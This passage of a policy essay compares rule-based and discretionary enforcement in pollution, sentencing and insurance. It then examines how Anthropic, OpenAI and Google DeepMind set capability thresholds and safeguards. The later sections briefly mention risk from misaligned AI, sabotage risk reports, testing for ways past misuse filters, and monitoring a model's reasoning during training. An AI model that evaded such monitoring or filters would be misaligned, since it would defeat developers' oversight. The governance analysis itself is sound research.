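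The study also can't show whether officials are consistent. Kang and Silveira assume that any part of a penalty their model fails to predict reflects unrecorded facts about the plant or the violation. If two officials disagreed about identical cases, the difference would be counted as unrecorded facts too. Some of the variation the model does explain is also troubling. Regulators acted as if a violation did 47% more harm in a county with high household income than in a poorer one. Kang and Silveira take this as a sign that regulators follow residents' wishes, but people in the poorer county might call it unequal protection.

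### Raising the stakes for repeat offenders

Charging more for each additional violation is a mild form of escalation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) escalates more explicitly under the Clean Air Act, and its system gives the most direct evidence on whether a graduated response works. A plant with an unresolved violation becomes a regular violator, and one with particularly serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator". A high priority violator faces more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs, and must resolve every outstanding violation to leave that status.

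*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates what this system achieves. Its data, as described in an earlier working paper, cover 107,705 plants in seven polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. The plants complied about 96% of the time.

| Per quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
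| Average fine, counting quarters without one | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance that the plant invests in a repair | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

The averages alone don't prove that escalation works, because high priority violators also have worse problems. Blundell and colleagues therefore modelled each plant's decision about when to pay for a repair, given the fines and inspections it could expect. They then simulated a system with the same fines for all violators. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep the damage at its actual level, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519%.

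A made-up example shows where such a large difference could come from. Suppose fines are $1,000 a quarter for the first year and $20,000 a quarter after that. A plant that makes its repair after three quarters pays $3,000, while one that does nothing for three years pays $164,000. A flat fine of $20,000 a quarter would put even more pressure on the second plant, but it would cost the first $60,000 for a problem it was already fixing. A flat fine of $1,000 a quarter would give the second plant little reason to make the repair. Escalation lets the regulator threaten large fines that few firms ever pay in full.

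The regulator also doesn't need to know what a repair costs each firm. Plants with cheap repairs tend to make them early, and the others wait until the pressure increases. Officials in California adjusted penalties to suit the plant, whereas EPA policy forbids adjusting them based on the agency's own view of a plant's underlying costs. A published ladder can thus partly replace an official's inside knowledge.

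Fines do not have to escalate very steeply. In the working paper's simulations, making them rise faster for high-priority violators had only a small effect on pollution. High-priority status itself seems to matter a good deal, since plants behaved as if it cost them $10,900 a quarter on top of any fines, possibly because it damaged their reputation.

All these estimates come from simulated plants, because the EPA never abolished escalation. They also compare escalation with no escalation, and don't separate the effect of a fixed matrix from that of discretionary judgement. The EPA's criteria for high priority status mixed the two. For instance, building without a required permit qualified automatically, while an official had to judge whether a lapse in record-keeping was "substantial". Because escalation depends on a plant's history, the findings support Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid more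 than a matrix based only on severity.

### An automatic trigger at the water meter

*Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports a rare randomised test of enforcing a rule without officials. The study covered limits on household water use in Fresno, California. The researchers randomly assigned households either to ordinary in-person inspections or to automated enforcement, in which a smart meter detected violations. They also varied the size of the fines.

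Automating a city's enforcement of its water-use rules raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14%. Violations fell by 17% and summer water use by 3%, while higher fines made little difference, which suggests that the chance of getting caught mattered more than the size of the fine. But complaints to the city rose about twelvefold, and the city cancelled the automated system. Human inspectors had left nearly all violators unpunished, mostly because they didn't notice the violations, and residents evidently preferred that. The rule was easy to automate because a meter can measure water use reliably. It is much harder to measure how dangerous an AI model is.

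### The same case before different people

In the pollution studies, officials often had good reason to treat two firms differently. Other research, such as the comparison of state and federal bank examiners, isolates differences in treatment that have no good reason.

A sentencing grid much like Minnesota's bound federal judges in the United States until the Supreme Court made it advisory in January 2005. Many courthouses assign cases to judges more or less at random, so if one judge's sentences are persistently longer than a colleague's, the cause is probably the judge and not the crimes. Anderson, Kling and Stith, in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), used this random assignment to study the grid's introduction. The expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months just before the grid to 3.9 months in its first years.

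Differences between judges grew after the sentencing guidelines became advisory in 2005. Crystal Yang's *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) used records of almost 400,000 defendants and found that these differences doubled. Ryan Scott's *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010) had already found a similar increase in the federal court in Boston. Yang also found that judges appointed after the change followed the grid less closely than those who had worked under it when it was binding. An advisory table may keep some of its influence through habit, but lose it as staff leave.

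Neither study shows whose sentences were right. Prosecutors also affect sentences by choosing the charges, so limiting judges' discretion can shift it to prosecutors, who are less visible. Similarly, the NRC's matrix shifts arguments to how a finding is rated.

Comparing averages also misses a lot of disagreement. Two judges might have the same average sentence even if one is harsh on fraud and the other on drugs. A noise audit measures this kind of disagreement by giving the same files to several professionals who work separately. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in *Noise* (2021). Executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two quotes, as when one underwriter quotes $10,000 and another $17,600. Among claims adjusters it was 43%. The audit covered a single company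 and used constructed cases, but the underwriters were doing their ordinary job.

### Formulas, experts and the broken leg

Agreement is only useful if the answer is reasonably accurate. William Grove and colleagues tested accuracy in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Each study compared an expert's predictions or diagnoses with those from a formula or table, for outcomes that researchers could check, such as an illness or a return to crime.

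Grove and colleagues found that the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the analysis, it was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close. Experience didn't remove the gap. The experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which is a concern if officials settle cases by telephoning the developer.

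Formulas are free of noise, and they weigh facts by how well those facts predicted past outcomes, while an expert may dwell on whatever is vivid. Both advantages depend on the formula including the right facts and on the future resembling the past.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic exception in 1954. A formula may reliably predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. A broken leg is too rare to have been in the formula's data, and its meaning is obvious. In the invented case of the AI developer with an open package server, the news that the developer would test a much stronger model on Monday was the same kind of fact.

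People see too many cases as "broken legs", exceptions that justify departing from the table. If a wrong departure does as much harm as a wrong answer from the table, departures help overall only when officials are right more than half the time. Few organisations know whether their officials are. A regulator that records each departure and the reasons for it, as the NRC does, can at least check later how many were right.

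### Why discretion wins some comparisons and loses others

Discretion did well in Gujarat because officials had information that random selection didn't use. Formulas did well in Grove's studies because the experts mostly had similar information to the formulas but combined it less reliably. These results fit together if officials are mainly useful for noticing things and formulas for weighing them. Officials are therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for keeping decisions consistent.

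That division is slightly too simple. The evidence for discretion comes from comparisons with crude alternatives: random visits, one schedule for every plant and a flat rate per violation. Kaplow's point about fine categories suggests that a more detailed rule could achieve some of the same gains as an official's discretion. Grove's results give some reason to expect that a decent formula for choosing inspections would beat officials who worked from the same records. It probably wouldn't beat officials who had the formula's ranking and could also use a tip-off from an employee.

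Regulators can treat like cases alike without giving every firm the same penalty. Californian regulators charged different amounts for similar violations and got compliance with fewer penalties as a result. Whether two cases are alike depends on whether the regulator is rating the fault or trying to change the firm's behaviour. A firm's costs and record are relevant only to changing its behaviour. A regulator could fix the rating by rule and still let officials consider those costs and that record when choosing the response.

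### A few developers and few precedents

An AI regulator that oversees half a dozen developers can visit them all, so it has little need to choose among firms. Within each firm, though, officials must decide which of thousands of test runs, log files and internal messages to read, with poor information about where the problems are. The Gujarat result applies fairly well to that choice. It favours letting inspectors follow leads, though a few random checks would still help find problems that nobody suspects.

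The case for formulas is weaker for AI safety findings. Researchers can build and test a formula for reoffending because thousands of people leave prison and some commit new crimes. Serious AI findings are few, and regulators rarely learn what would have happened if they had responded differently. Simple scoring may still help. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights often predicts better than experts do, so a useful table doesn't need finely estimated weights. But whoever writes the table has to know which factors matter, and with a new technology that list may be wrong within a year. "Broken legs", cases where a decisive fact is missing from the table, will also be more common when there is less past experience to draw on.

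Consistency matters as much for a regulator with six firms as for one with six thousand, but it is much harder to check from the smaller regulator's ordinary casework. Suppose findings are spread evenly in severity from 0 to 10, two officials' ratings each have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and one official is a full point harsher than the other. If each rates ten different findings, the gap between their average ratings has a standard error of about 1.3 points, mostly because one may happen to get more serious cases. That is enough to hide the difference in harshness, and reducing the error to half a point would take about 70 findings each. If they instead rate the same ten files separately, the differences in severity cancel out and the error falls below 0.4 points. A small regulator can therefore measure its noise before it has any real precedents by having officials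 rate the same invented findings.

Escalation is the hardest to carry over to AI. The plants in Blundell and colleagues' study stay in one place for years, and their owners weigh the cost of a repair against many future quarters of fines. The threat of escalation weakens if a developer expects to retire the faulty model before the regulator reaches the next step. A delay as long as California's, two and a half years between violation and penalty, would give a developer time to retire several models. An escalating scheme for AI would need to move faster and attach the heavier status to the developer, so that it also applied to the next model.

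## How AI developers' capability thresholds are written

Some AI developers have already written policies with graduated responses that carry over from one model to the next, but they apply these policies to themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted the first such policy that September. Twelve developers had published one by the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the 2025 versions.

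The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all link safeguards to capability thresholds, but some do so more firmly than others.

### What the words leave open

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and then use such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

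The policy gives no figure for "significantly", so someone has to decide what it means. Suppose 100 science graduates try a planning exercise for such a weapon, and 20 succeed with a search engine but 35 with the model. One reviewer may call that significant help, while another may object that the exercise left out the laboratory work. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which covers both a microbiologist and a software engineer. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

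Anthropic is more precise about the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that such a team might have millions of dollars, that the specialists number in the hundreds, and that the weapon could do as much damage as Covid-19. These details leave less room for disagreement, but staff still have to imagine the outcome of a project that nobody can ethically run.

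The threshold for automated AI research is the most quantitative. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, "effective" computing power grows 9-fold in a normal year because hardware use triples and algorithms become three times better. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), or two normal years' growth in one.

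The hard part is choosing the baseline rate of progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI assistance, but AI tools keep it at a factor of 9. The tools have doubled the pace, because progress at the slower rate would take two years to reach a factor of 9. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't count this case, because overall progress would not be speeding up. It had already revised the threshold in April, and it admits that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize".

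The word "expects" also matters. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not anything it had observed in current ones. Well-informed readers can disagree about whether such a threshold has been met, even with the same data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

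OpenAI's research threshold has a similar problem. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the threshold if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Nobody has ever given a whole company such assistants, so OpenAI can only compare the model's effect with a guess.

### From threshold to response

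The three frameworks have the same steps, though not always in the same order. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
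| Threshold | One or two written descriptions per domain | "High" and "Critical" in each domain | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Test | No fixed list; staff argue from all the evidence | Automated tests, with deeper expert studies where needed | Repeated tests meant to give early warning |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
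| Safeguards | Anthropic's own plan, beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Before release at High; during development as well at Critical | Security against theft of the model, and a safety case before general release |
| If they are missing | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | No release at High; no further development at Critical | No general release until the internal body accepts the safety case |

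"Misaligned" AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Anthropic's policy is the most explicitly tabular. The left column lists thresholds, the middle column lists the measures Anthropic plans to take itself, and the right column lists those it thinks every leading developer should take. At the lower weapons threshold, the two sets of measures nearly match. Anthropic maintains filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and protection against theft, and it expects these to satisfy the right column too.

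At the automated research threshold, the right column and Anthropic's own plan differ widely. The right column calls for a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, nor could anyone inside the company, including the chief executive. Anthropic's plan lists research into better security, central logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour, and a stronger internal team to find ways past the filters.

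Anthropic puts such plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals, not hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method that finds as many ways past its weapons filters as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027, reported success in October 2026, and removed the goal from the roadmap. The target is clear and checkable, but it measures how well Anthropic searches for weaknesses, not whether the filters are strong enough.

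Anthropic records its decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve it and decide whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic must get an outside review if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the company has removed a lot of relevant information from the public report. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop Anthropic from proceeding.

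OpenAI's written rule is stricter. At High, it won't release a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. The requirements at High vary by domain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists security controls for all three domains and protection against misuse for weapons and cyber abilities, and finds that only a High cyber rating appears to trigger safeguards against the model itself misbehaving inside the company. It also notes that OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical. Until OpenAI does so, the framework requires it to halt development of any model that reaches that level. This rule is easy to follow while no model has reached Critical, but a company with an expensive, half-finished model would have a strong incentive to specify safeguards quickly.

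OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of that text. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. An outsider reading both this document and the framework can't tell which decisions the group must review.

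Google DeepMind's framework gives the least detail about who decides. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the April 2026 version with improvements, including a second set of capability levels and a stronger security standard. But it describes the new governance section as thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

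### How far this resembles a fixed matrix

The great advantage of a capability threshold over the NRC's matrix is that it can trigger a response before anyone has done anything wrong. But the frameworks contain no rule for the developer in the invented case, which reported a closed network but ran an open one. Anthropic does investigate employees' reports that it has broken its own policy, but its promise of "appropriate and proportional corrective action" leaves the response entirely to discretion.

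The scales also have few levels. OpenAI's first framework had four, and the 2025 version has two. OpenAI applies them to each domain separately, so a model that falls just short of High in all three domains triggers nothing under the rule. The NRC designed its matrix to catch that sort of accumulation.

The most important difference is that the developer both rates the model and carries out the response. Nuclear licensees argue for a lower colour, but NRC staff make the decision. At an AI company, the people who rate the model report to the same leaders as the people who need to ship it. Even honest staff may lean towards the interpretation that lets work continue. Because one company rates all its own models, these errors would consistently lean the same way and would not average out.

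The closest thing to a fixed matrix comes from China. In their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, draw two lines for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that society shouldn't tolerate. The lines create three zones:

| Zone | Response |
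|---|---|
| Green | Routine release, with continued monitoring |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled release |
| Red | Suspension of development, release or both |

Each zone has its own response, and the worst zone requires the developer to stop regardless of what competitors do. The matrix also includes a middle step that many if-then promises leave out, in which the developer must slow down but may continue. It is still loose, because "stronger safeguards" could mean almost anything, the matrix doesn't specify whether to suspend development or release, and the developer decides which zone its own model is in.

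### Acting before the evidence is in

Developers have kept several kinds of discretion. One of them strengthens the response by letting a developer treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold when tests are inconclusive. OpenAI did this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model. If it had waited for proof, it would have continued developing the model under weaker controls.

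Anthropic built the same caution into version 2.0 of its policy in 2024 by requiring staff to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This reverses the burden of proof and works well as long as models are clearly weak. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 it had become hard to rule out its automated research threshold with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore decided to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This was sensible, because when a rating becomes too noisy, a regulator or developer can tie a response that takes little effort to something easier to judge.

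### What rivals do

Discretion can also weaken the response. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The press report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the clause to growing commercial pressure. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions resemble the NRC's deviation procedure, except that OpenAI approves its own deviations.

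Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0. It had previously committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under version 2.2, it could release a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the matching safeguards were in place. A footnote already allowed lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

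The new version replaces this general pledge with commitments for particular situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay when several developers are equally advanced and at least one is careless, although this is probably the most dangerous situation and perhaps the most likely.

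Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused development to build safeguards while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also reserves the right to pause in any circumstances, and requires the board and the Trust to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are as bad or worse.

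Anthropic has a separate reason for dropping fixed lists of safeguards, and its own record provides fairly good evidence for it. Its first policy required testing every three months, which Anthropic says pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly. The policy also prescribed how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's abilities, and a sixfold safety margin between tested models and the next threshold. Version 2.0, about thirteen months later, dropped the computing and margin requirements because new research could make the methods outdated and nobody could estimate the margin reliably. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the margin.

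None of that required giving up the pledge to stop. The reply to the collective action argument is that a promise to pause is only worth having if it binds when pausing is expensive, as Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example shows. A developer also judges for itself how careless its rivals are, usually with little information about their safeguards. If two developers adopt such clauses, each can cite the other's lower standards to justify lowering its own.

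Anthropic could answer that a pledge it would have broken under pressure was never worth much, and that a candid report is better than a false promise. This has some merit, but Anthropic's argument supports an exception to the pledge, with evidence and a named approver, more than it supports a replacement. The old footnote already provided an exception. A pause by default, which the board could lift for published reasons, would have let Anthropic respond to a reckless competitor while still requiring it to explain why it was not stopping.

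Anthropic also has discretion to change the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic published four more versions in the five months after version 3.0. Most of the changes were small, and it recorded all of them, which is good practice. But a company that can rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it isn't bound in the way a reactor operator is.

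### How reviewers have scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management principles from established safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

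The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have reached 52%, so almost half the available marks were for things that nobody did fully. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, name a capability at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks they hadn't thought of.

These scores measure documents against a standard from older industries. They don't measure how dangerous a company's models are, and a company might write a vague policy and behave carefully, or the reverse. The review also predates Anthropic's version 3.0 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Anthropic's gap on pausing has probably widened since then, while its regular Risk Reports might earn it more marks for analysis.

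The thresholds also cover risks unevenly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. When OpenAI introduced these conditions in 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticised this, arguing that society could hardly defend itself against persuasion at the old Critical level, even with notice. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in the risk tiers of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it wrote to match new laws. OpenAI's two documents now give different lists of its most serious risks.

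### Capability or risk

One objection to capability thresholds is that society cares about harm, and a capability is only one cause of it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines the alternative of stating directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. For example, a developer might promise that its model will add no more than a set number of percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs more than a given amount.

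A risk threshold is attractive because it would give the developer credit for filters that stop misuse, and would let the public compare AI's risks with those of dams, drugs and reactors. To take made-up numbers, suppose 50 groups a year would try to use a model for an attack that kills 1,000 people, and the model raises each group's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. That adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, or 100 expected deaths. If filters stop 95% of the attempts, 5 expected deaths remain. The filters cut the risk by a factor of 20 without changing the model's capability.

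Developers hesitate because this calculation depends on how many groups would attempt an attack, which nobody knows. AI-assisted attacks have no long record comparable to the one behind the NRC's colours. If the number of groups is somewhere between 5 and 500, the expected deaths with filters range from 0.5 to 50, so a limit of 10 could be met easily or missed badly. A developer that wanted to release the model could choose the low end of the range without saying anything plainly false.

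Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which developers first set risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. This seems right to the extent that it forces developers to explain why they put a threshold where they did. The explanation would still rest on rough estimates, but critics could at least see and dispute them.

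In its Risk Reports, Anthropic now assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. But it sets no maximum for that risk, so the reports inform a judgement but don't trigger a predetermined response.

### Compute and other stand-ins

Capability is hard to measure, so some thresholds use a proxy, most commonly training compute. A developer knows this figure before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the hardware. Regulators use it to decide which models deserve attention, while developers have mostly used it to decide when to test. Under version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic carried out a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or a model had received six months of improvements after its main training.

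A trigger like this brings tests sooner when progress speeds up. At the rate in Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 9 a year, effective compute grows fourfold, enough to prompt a new test, in about seven and a half months. If the pace doubled, to a factor of 81 a year, the next test would come in less than four months, whereas tests on a fixed calendar would come no sooner. The weakness is that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Two models with equal compute can differ greatly in how well they break into computer systems, because of their training data or the tools they have.

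OpenAI has proposed measuring the output instead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on shared capability limits. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit. The limits would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and on other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction.

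Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, so it would suit a shared set of thresholds. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become far more dangerous without passing a limit. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. A common measure would need at least a text that no developer had trained on and a third party to run the test.

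## How capability thresholds worked in 2025 and 2026

Developers applied their capability thresholds to more than a dozen models in 2025 and 2026. For the most important models, they published enough to show whether the written policy determined the response or managers chose it. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, an early case, describes tests of how much the model could help someone acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the help was enough to require its third level of safeguards, so it released the model with them. The policy specified those safeguards, but managers decided to apply them without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI made the same kind of decision about hacking in 2026.

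### OpenAI's cyber levels, from High to Critical

In November 2025, OpenAI judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable at cybersecurity but below the High threshold. Soon afterwards, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, explains how the company reached that decision.

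OpenAI found that past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had each required three skills: finding serious flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and gave each test a "canary" threshold, an early-warning score. A model that missed any of the three scores was below High, but one that passed all three might still be below it, because the tests leave out things such as defenders who fight back. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it was High, but could no longer rule it out.

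This is close to an automatic trigger, and it was sensitive to small differences. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measured by having models attack web applications with known flaws. It scored 87% on that test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran each of 34 challenges three times, so the gap is about three extra successes in 102 attempts. Two equally capable models would often differ by that much by chance. The gap was wider on simulated networks, where the new model solved 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one solved 8.

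Another set of tests might have produced a different rating. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks and 72% of its attempts at finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.2-thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, scored 100% and 80%, although Irregular ran it with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI based the High rating on what it could not exclude, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* fairly describes the rating as "a conservative deployment posture".

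The rating changed how people could use the model. OpenAI added automatic monitors that send suspicious requests to an older, less capable model, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains. People who often use the riskier functions have to verify their identity and can lose access for repeated misuse. The framework left OpenAI's staff to decide which safeguards would be enough.

Six months later, OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests on Astra that it could not rule out Critical. It announced this the next day, 7 August. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the reasoning and actions of the model wherever Astra worked as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI acted far faster than the NRC rates serious findings, partly because it didn't have to prove anything to anyone else first.

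OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm Critical rating. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws. Experts then tried it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

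The new rating had a limited effect. OpenAI had introduced most of the extra controls in the previous weeks, and it announced in the same document that Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and, according to the news agency AFP, began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI's framework would have required it to stop developing Astra altogether if the model was rated Critical without the right safeguards. That never happened, because OpenAI declared the model Critical and the safeguards sufficient on the same day. In the 25 days before that, some work on Astra continued under the new controls, and on 28 August, four days before the designation, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions. The threshold influenced what OpenAI did, but managers controlled when it took effect, and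 nobody outside the company can tell whether the date of the Critical rating depended on when the evidence was complete or on when the safeguards were ready.

### Anthropic's thresholds and Claude Opus 5.5

Three weeks after OpenAI's designation, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 assessed the model against two weapons thresholds and one for automated AI research. Anthropic treated the model as past the lower weapons threshold, CB-1 (known weapons), but below the higher one, CB-2 (new weapons). It also judged that the model was far from being able to replace Anthropic's research staff, and it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

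The first of these judgements followed the policy, because Anthropic already treated earlier models as past CB-1 and the matching safeguards carried over. CB-2 required more discretion. In June, Anthropic said that placing Claude Mythos 5 below that threshold was a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and on 1 September it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold too, with some uncertainty. Under the reasoning OpenAI applied to Astra, that much doubt might have been enough to treat the models as past the threshold. Anthropic kept them below it but gave the public versions expanded biological safeguards anyway, and did the same for Opus 5.5. A company can more easily remove a safeguard it has chosen to add than one its policy requires, though users may notice little difference between the two approaches.

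Anthropic put Opus 5.5 below CB-2 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly, and the newer model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in the older one. Such comparisons save work, but they can miss gradual change. Suppose CB-2 lies at 100 on a scale of ability, and a company has carefully placed one model at 92. If each successor scores 3 points higher than the last, each differs only modestly from its predecessor, but the third exceeds the threshold. Anthropic published four such assessments between 9 June and 22 September.

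The evidence on AI research was thinner than the classification suggests. Anthropic cites outside testing by METR (2026) as consistent with its conclusion. METR spent ten working days and used five tasks to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR said the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". It drafted the published summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

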